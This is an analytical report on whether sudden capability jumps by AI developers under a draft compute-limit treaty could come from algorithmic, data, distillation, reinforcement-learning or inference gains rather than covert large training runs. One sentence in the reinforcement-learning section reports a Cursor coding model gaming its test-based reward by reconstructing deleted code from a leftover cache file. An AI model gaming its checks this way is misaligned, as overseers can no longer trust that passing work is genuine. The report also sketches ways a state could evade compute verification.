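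Evidence from frontier models is less favourable to an innocent explanation. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, into contributions from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and factors specific to the model. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute used to train the top model rose almost 5,000-fold over that period, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

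At lower scores, their findings were closer to Scher's picture. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell fiftyfold in about two years, from roughly 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21. Under the draft treaty, a training run of the smaller size would need neither approval nor monitoring.

This is good evidence about where past progress came from, but weaker evidence about what a developer could do under a compute limit. Every leading company was adding compute as fast as it could, so none tried to advance the frontier with a fixed amount. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that GPT-5, a newer flagship, used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into the later training of a smaller model. Even an advance at the frontier therefore doesn't establish that the developer used more compute.

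### Small steps and sudden leaps

An average rate is a poor guide to how much efficiency can change in a single release. The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, offers an unusually complete record of small improvements. Entrants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips in the least time. METR classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Shallow or moderate changes, such as upgrading a software library or adjusting a schedule, accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5. Most of the progress came from techniques that entrants borrowed from elsewhere.

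The contest measures time, so some of the speedup came from using the chips more efficiently. METR cites two analyses that put the gain in FLOP efficiency since the original GPT-2 at only 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a much less even history, in which one change of architecture outweighs everything else. Both accounts can be true if most years bring many small gains and a few years bring a very large one. Even small gains can look like a leap from outside when a developer releases them all at once.

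A large gain can surprise the developer too. Some methods help little in small tests and help a lot only in a big run. The reverse is also common. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described improvements that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. A government may therefore be telling the truth when it says it didn't expect its new model to be so good.

Models from the same company also vary widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that, after controlling for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the ratio was 186. Some of this variation comes from specialisation or tuning to the test and doesn't reflect general ability. Even so, because the variation is so wide, a single surprisingly efficient model is weak evidence of a covert run.

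A compute limit might still prevent such advances if the research behind them needed large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Twenty-four of them each took less than 10^22 FLOP, and all 36 each took less than 10^24. The original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19. Nine innovations needed almost no compute, since they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a full model to check them.

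Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so discovery took more compute than they show, but researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The larger problem is that the innovations that took little compute are mostly old. Of the eight from 2024, only one took less than 10^22 FLOP. Among innovations with measurable compute use, the compute used in experiments has grown by about 2.5× a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Recent practice therefore supports the innocent explanation less well than the two-thirds figure suggests. Even so, a developer could carry out experiments of the size used in 2024 without any single run approaching the draft treaty's ceiling.

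### Better training data

Much of the estimated algorithmic progress may be progress in data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Early models trained on loosely sorted web text, while recent ones train on text that developers have cleaned, selected and often generated for the tasks they care about. Millidge suspects that the older Llama 2 would beat the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody cares about this ability. As evidence of how much developers spend on data, he notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from the big AI developers.

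The simplest improvement is filtering, which means removing poor text before training. DataComp-LM, a large project from 2024, tested filtering by comparing how efficiently models learned from different collections of web text. It reported a tenfold gain in compute efficiency for its own filtered collection. Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the older collections in that study were within 3× of one another.

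In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a more direct comparison of data and algorithms, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and worked out how much compute each change saved. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and making the same switch in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

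Those two figures multiply to about 44×. But the yearly rate that Patel and Han measured for both changes together, 1.57×, compounds to only about 15× over the six years. Here again, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains.

Patel and Han worked at a scale 100,000 times smaller than the draft treaty's ceiling, and the gain from filtering may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one can learn from so much text that a developer who filters too strictly will run out of new material and have to repeat what is left. Forethought cites a study that found filtering became harmful with enough compute. A party's claim that better filtering caused a jump is therefore more convincing if its model is small.

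Synthetic data, text that a model generates for training, avoids the shortage of good human text. A developer can have a model rewrite a badly written page clearly, or produce thousands of worked problems in a subject that the web covers poorly. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models, small systems trained largely on synthetic data, as an example of how far it can reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The size of this effect is less certain than that of filtering. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they list as an open question whether expanding a small, high-quality collection works better than training on it several times.

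Synthetic data also complicates estimates of training compute. Generating the text takes compute, and so did training the model that generates it. Estimates for the new model usually leave out both, so it looks more efficient than the whole process that produced it.

### Distillation

Distillation takes this further, with the stronger model as teacher and the new one as student. In its fullest form, the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. It minimises

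L = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In ordinary pretraining the student would see only the one token that actually came next. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible and by how much, so each example carries more information. An outsider who can only send questions to the teacher doesn't usually see all these probabilities, but can still train a student on the written answers.

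A small run can inherit the results of a large one through distillation because the teacher model has already learned, from trillions of tokens of uneven text, which patterns are worth learning. The student gets those patterns in a clean form and skips most of the search. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the compute saving may not carry over to modern systems.

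Researchers disagree about whether to count savings from distillation when estimating efficiency. Some studies exclude distilled models because the student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Scher includes them, arguing that developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. His approach is better for judging a suspected breach, because the question is whether a run within the compute limit could have produced the model by any available means.

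Distillation is a much better explanation for a developer catching up than for one taking the lead. Epoch AI notes that it lets a developer reach existing abilities more cheaply but doesn't produce higher ones. It keeps producing gains only while someone trains better teacher models. If every country kept to the same limit, developers could still use the strongest models from before the agreement as teachers, but student models would gain less and less as they approached that level.

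In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, and said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and other technical signs. Outsiders can't check most of this without Anthropic's records. Even if the allegations are accurate, they don't show how much the companies' models gained from Claude's answers. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how quickly DeepSeek approached OpenAI's first reasoning model, but it also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Chinese developers have not caught up through distillation alone.

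Even at the alleged scale, training on the exchanges would take little compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 32 billion tokens. A model with 30 billion active parameters could train on all of that once using about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 1 percent of the draft treaty's ceiling and below the level at which a run would need approval.

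A developer that did this might break the teacher's terms of service, and perhaps national law, while staying well within a compute limit. To clear itself of a covert run, its government would then have to admit that one of its companies had copied a rival's model. Signs of distillation in the model's answers could support that explanation, but only if they point to a teacher that the developer could have used lawfully under the limit. A country could also train a large model in secret, use it as a teacher and release only the student, whose own training run would be small, declared and within the rules.

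## Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Better algorithms and better data mostly reduce the compute needed for pretraining. Reinforcement learning on reasoning happens after pretraining, when the model can already write fluent text, and rewards the model for solving problems. In the first reasoning models, released in late 2024, this stage used little compute and raised scores a great deal, so it is one of the most plausible innocent explanations for a capability jump. Developers have since expanded it so much that this stage alone could exceed a low compute limit.

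### The training loop

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the software draws a batch of problems, has the model write several answers to each, scores the answers, and adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The next round uses the adjusted model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to study how the results improve with compute. Their usual round had 48 problems with 16 answers each.

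In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The size of the adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the model's other answers to the same problem:

advantage = score − average score on that problem

If the model gets 4 of its 16 answers right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The model writes its own worked solutions, so nobody has to supply them.

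The loop needs a huge number of correct scores. These are easy to produce in mathematics, where software can compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming, where it can run tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a typical exercise for the company's coding model. An AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests supply the reward. The tests can still reward the wrong behavior. In one case, the model reconstructed part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

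The gains are smaller where answers are hard to check, as they are for essays. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, reasoning models were far ahead of ordinary ones in competition mathematics but barely ahead in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models also did well on a test of open-ended creative answers, so the pattern has exceptions. Still, a jump concentrated in mathematics and programming fits this explanation better than an equal jump in everything.

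The loop also needs a good model to start from. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, the average score and every advantage are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81 percent for a model that solves the problem once in ten tries, but less than 2 percent for one that solves it once in a thousand.

Better pretraining therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive. Khatri and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters and on the much larger Llama 4 Scout. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower prediction error after pretraining also led to better reinforcement learning results for an earlier Cursor model. So a country that already had a strong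 pretrained model when a compute limit took effect could get much more from a small permitted run than a country starting from scratch.

### Cheap gains in the first reasoning models

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 are the clearest before-and-after pair. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o the likely starting point for o1. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.8, and o1, released less than a month later, scores 142.3. The error ranges don't overlap. At the pace since 2024 of about 15 points a year, a gain of 12.5 points would take about ten months.

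Epoch AI also estimated how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect, again using a fitted curve of scores against compute, this time for OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of advanced science questions. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely took less than 20 percent more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. An observer who inferred o1's compute from its score would therefore have suspected a training run many times larger than the real one.

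The ninefold figure is rough. Epoch AI's estimates for a pair of Anthropic models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. About half of that gain, on a multiplicative scale, seems to have come from the model reasoning for longer when it answers, which leaves about threefold for the training itself.

Some models used even less compute for this stage. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10^20 FLOP for reinforcement learning, less than 0.01 percent of its pretraining compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP, or less than 1 percent. Both models scored well for their time, but they had first been trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so these figures leave out much of what produced their abilities.

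Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains. Although $1 million was a trivial sum for a leading AI company, it bought roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP by Epoch AI's conversion of cloud prices. That is half of the draft treaty's ceiling for a new model and five times its separate ceiling for further training of an existing one, so reinforcement learning that is cheap compared with a frontier run could still breach the treaty.

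### How the stage grew

Developers had an obvious reason to use more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage. Khatri and colleagues cite a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Growth that fast can't continue for long. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up with pretraining in eight months. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about 4× a year.

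The largest developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the available figures come mostly from smaller or more open projects, and they measure slightly different things. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured about 1.4 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning in the development of one family of language models. Cursor reports that 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The rest went into training Kimi K2.5, the open Moonshot AI model it started from.

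| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01% of pretraining | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% of pretraining | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's first reasoning models (2024) | 1% to 30% of the base model's compute (assumed range) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 20% of pretraining | Epoch AI |
| One measured family of models (2026) | 17% of total compute, leaving out data generation | *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* |
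| Composer 2.5 (2026) | at most 85% of total compute, since the figure includes other training | Cursor |

Reinforcement learning seems to have grown from a negligible part of training to a substantial one by 2026, and in some specialised models it may be the largest part. Besides chips, developers pay for training environments, the collections of tasks and checking software that it depends on. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year.

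Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning's share of the training budget should keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share grows with the total budget, in experiments that included models as small as 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and that pretraining keeps the largest share. Neither result settles what is best for a frontier model.

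### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning compute grows:

R = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C_RL)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C_RL of reinforcement learning compute. It starts at R_0 and approaches a ceiling, R_max. C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, they measured a B of about 2 for their own recipe, ScaleRL. At B = 2, raising compute ninefold, from a third of C_mid to three times C_mid, takes the model from 10 percent of the possible gain to 90 percent. Another ninefold increase can add at most the remaining 10 percent.

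A developer on the steep part of this curve could honestly attribute a sudden gain to a modest increase in compute, but one near the top would need another explanation. A better method can also raise the ceiling. In an early version of one training recipe, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent without a larger run.

The curve predicts performance well within a single run. When fitted to the first half of the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, it closely matched the second half. But the curve mainly tracks performance on problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it is weaker evidence of how far the gains carry over to other work.

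The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for OpenAI's models is much less encouraging. Epoch AI examines it in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute for answering raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that methods have probably improved a lot since. In experiments, Khatri and colleagues' recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one.

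The index scores also suggest that the gains requiring the least compute came first. o3 scored 146.8, only 4.5 points above o1, after a tenfold increase in reasoning compute. Four months of ordinary progress would bring a similar gain. Reinforcement learning is therefore a strong innocent explanation for a sudden leap by a developer that has just adopted it. A similar leap by a developer that has used it heavily for two years would more likely require a new method or much more compute.

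### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI scored them at 137.2 and 150.0, a rise of almost 13 points in just over five months, about twice the usual pace. Each earlier GPT generation had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to follow that pattern.

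Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with these techniques could match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older-style post-training.

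OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments, too much training data and too much time while Anthropic was ahead in coding. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from GPT-4o. If so, later training raised the index score by 20 points without a new base model. Epoch AI is less sure of this and thinks o3 may have started from GPT-4.1.

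Inferring training compute from benchmark scores would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. The method would have overestimated GPT-5's compute, and it underestimated that of GPT-4.5, which scored poorly for its size. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 from scores was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI later used satellite images and other evidence to estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, that implies between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times the estimate from scores.

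The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, since its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A limit on the training compute of a single model wouldn't necessarily restrict those experiments. A foreign government might see busy data centres followed by a much better model and suspect a secret large run, when the data centres had been running thousands of small, lawful ones.

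Epoch AI also expected GPT-5 to be an exception. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget, tripling it nearly triples the total, so the next leap made this way would noticeably increase training compute.

### New ability or more reliable ability

How large a sudden gain can be depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model. It may teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make rare successes common. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

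pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The original models could also already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, by contrast, could add reasoning that the model had lacked.

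A better model can lose this comparison. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time, and training raises one rate to 90 percent but lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

Later work found cases with the opposite result. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which about 2,000 training steps on a small model produced solution strategies that the original model had not shown. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion about training that presents problems in a planned order.

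Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Alibaba model on mathematics. On most mathematics tests, the trained model did better than the original when given one attempt at each problem but worse when given 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Even if every answer had reached its maximum length, the training would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's threshold for approval.

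Cheng and colleagues don't take the BoxNet result as proof of new ability. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of choosing a workable strategy, even 1,024 attempts will usually miss it, and training can then make that existing strategy common. They also compared the methods used in 16 answers to each question before and after training. About 13 percent of the later answers used a method absent from the earlier ones, but a method the model already used 5 percent of the time would have a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers. For now, the evidence suggests that most of the gain comes from making existing abilities reliable, at least in short training runs. Epoch AI argues that larger runs have also let models complete some long tasks that the earlier model could not have completed with any amount of extra answering time.

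If reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability, it can produce a large gain quickly and with little compute, but only once for each pretrained model. An outsider with access to the model before this training could estimate the possible gain by sampling many answers. On BoxNet, for example, greater reliability alone could have raised performance from 3.8 percent to 34 percent. Such gains can be dramatic in long tasks, where an error at any step ruins the result.

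If reinforcement learning creates new ability, the original model doesn't limit the gains, which can continue as long as the developer can supply harder problems and more compute. Larger jumps would then be possible, but a very large one would also be better evidence of a very large training run. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, a second leap from what appears to be the same pretrained model would be surprising and would call for another explanation, such as a new base model.

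### Training that resembles ordinary use

Reinforcement learning is hard to interpret as evidence in a dispute because most of its chip time is spent writing answers, which is also what a model does for its customers. Khatri and colleagues divide their chips into generators, which run software designed for using a finished model, and trainers. Only the trainers calculate changes to the parameters, and they send the new parameters to the generators during the run. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the generators used most of the GPU-hours and energy.

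Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so if the developer uses every answer once, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. It still takes most of the time because chips run far below their peak speed when they produce text one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20 percent of peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pretraining.

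An observer who counts the chips in a cluster and assumes they run at 40 percent of peak speed would overestimate the computation in a reinforcement learning run by a factor of four if the chips actually ran at 10 percent. The observer might then accuse a country that had stayed within the limit. An observer could also miss a forbidden run if a country declared that a data centre serves customers but used it to generate answers for the run. The chips that train the model would still have to be somewhere, but there could be far fewer of them.

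The total also depends on what the agreement counts, as with AlphaGo Zero's practice games. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. Scoring takes almost no compute when software checks a number, but it can take a lot when another large model acts as the judge.

Cursor has removed most of the distinction between training and use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company serves its coding model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, and updates the model as often as every five hours. The training uses answers the model gave in users' sessions, so the company would have generated that text anyway. Each update brings a small improvement. In one test, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by about 2 percent.

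Frequent small updates can together pass a compute threshold. Suppose a model has 30 billion active parameters and learns from 2 billion tokens in each five-hour cycle. One update takes about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, far below any threshold in the draft treaty. After two months of continuous updates, the total would pass 10^23 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for further training of an existing model. Whether that is a breach depends on whether the updates count as one training run or as several hundred.

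## Running the same model differently

A developer can also get much better results from a model without further training by using more inference compute, better scaffolding or better elicitation. None of these adds to training compute, so a country could raise its scores this way without coming near a compute limit. Daley gives this as one reason why training compute can't be a permanent proxy for capability. How suspicious a jump looks therefore depends partly on how much these methods can improve results, and on which tasks.

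### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, however hard the problem is. To use more computation on an answer, it has to write more tokens, as reasoning models do. The model reads its earlier reasoning as it writes, so it can store intermediate results, notice a mistake and try another approach.

The amount of reasoning varies greatly. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, designed so that nobody can prepare for the individual puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think system used 138,000. The higher setting often uses more tokens than a task needs, but the extra tokens may determine whether it solves a harder puzzle.

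Developers can also run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best result. Suppose it solves a certain kind of programming task 5 percent of the time. By the pass@k formula, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If a model solves a programming task 5 percent of the time, a developer can generate 50 answers, run the program's tests on all of them, and submit one that passes. This raises the success rate to 92 percent without changing the model, but uses 50 times as much computation on each task.

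Repeated attempts usually raise the success rate less than they would if they were independent. A 5 percent success rate is often an average over tasks of different difficulty. If the model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance of solving the others, 50 attempts at each task will solve about half of them. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing.

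Models also repeat their own mistakes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit up to 999 answers per run, but ended a run after three essentially identical answers in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, 31 percent of runs ended this way even though the model received feedback that each answer was wrong, while only 0.3 percent ran out of tokens.

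The other difficulty is picking out the correct answer. The 92 percent figure assumes a checker that recognises it, such as a program's tests or software that verifies proofs. Without one, a developer who picks an answer at random will be right only 5 percent of the time. Choosing the most common answer works only if the right one comes up more often than any particular wrong one, and at a 5 percent success rate a single common mistake can appear more often. An imperfect checker also reduces the gain. If it accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong, and the success rate drops from 92 to about 51 percent.

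McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model gains from having its answers checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, letting a model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when the software told it whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without that feedback. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

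They also tried splitting a fixed number of tokens across ten short runs instead of using them all in one long run. This raised the score on the same exam from 42 to 61 percent, again counting a question as solved if any answer was correct. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, the gain was only 3 points, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs. Some problems probably need all the tokens in a single run.

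Teams of agents combine repeated attempts with a division of labour. One copy of the model plans, others carry out parts of the work, and another reviews the results. The reviewer can catch mistakes, but if it is the same model, it may miss the ones the others make. More agents do not guarantee a better result. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most developers report their own scores, a team with six fixed roles scored 38.1 percent on a set of public puzzle games in May 2026 and cost $18,000. In July, a coding agent that wrote and tested its own simulation of each game scored 99.0 percent for $400. The two entries may have used different models, which could explain some of the difference.

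### What a larger budget buys

Success on hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model may use, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular from March 2026. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the last takes 25 million.

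Runs with these budgets still cost little and use little compute. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing that many tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP, or 1/100,000 of the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run.

A larger token budget can improve a model's results enough to make it look like a new generation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks at 80 percent reliability, rather than the 50 percent METR uses. The horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months, a pace at which a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

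A better model can matter more than a bigger token budget, though. In another study, AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. But with the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

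Outside hacking, the results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, but they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also added 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Extra computation would therefore be a weak explanation for a sudden improvement in medical advice.

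### Trading inference for training

Toby Ord has warned that developers could get around a limit on training by shifting computation to inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined this possibility for the draft treaty's thresholds. He used a test of advanced science questions to compare models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. He estimated that the models with less training needed about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to reach the same score. This figure is rough, because the token counts he gives, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14.

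If each tenfold reduction in training requires 25 times as much inference, a thousandfold reduction would require about 16,000 times as much. In practice, scores levelled off as inference budgets grew in every period he examined, and models with more training did better at every budget. Extra inference can therefore plausibly explain a model that seems to exceed the limit several times over, but probably not one that seems to exceed it a thousandfold.

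An old model's results could also improve simply because inference gets cheaper and its owner can afford to run it for longer. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median of 73× a year. An amount of inference that a developer could afford only for a demonstration one year might be routine the next.

A developer can make some of these gains permanent by running a model at length and using its best answers as synthetic training data for a new one. Ruiloba Portilla considers this the more serious threat to training thresholds, since cheap inference lowers the cost of producing good training data. Public data don't show how extensively the leading companies have used this method.

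### Tools and scaffolding

A language model on its own only turns one piece of text into another. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that lets it act. In the simplest kind, known as ReAct, the model outputs an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces its next action. The scaffold also determines what stays in the model's input when the text grows too long.

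The effect of memory is especially clear in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players must figure out without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's service to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

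| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7 percent in the Standard harness to 99.9 percent in the adapter, and the better run cost less. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra did far better in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both, so more reasoning doesn't always cost more.

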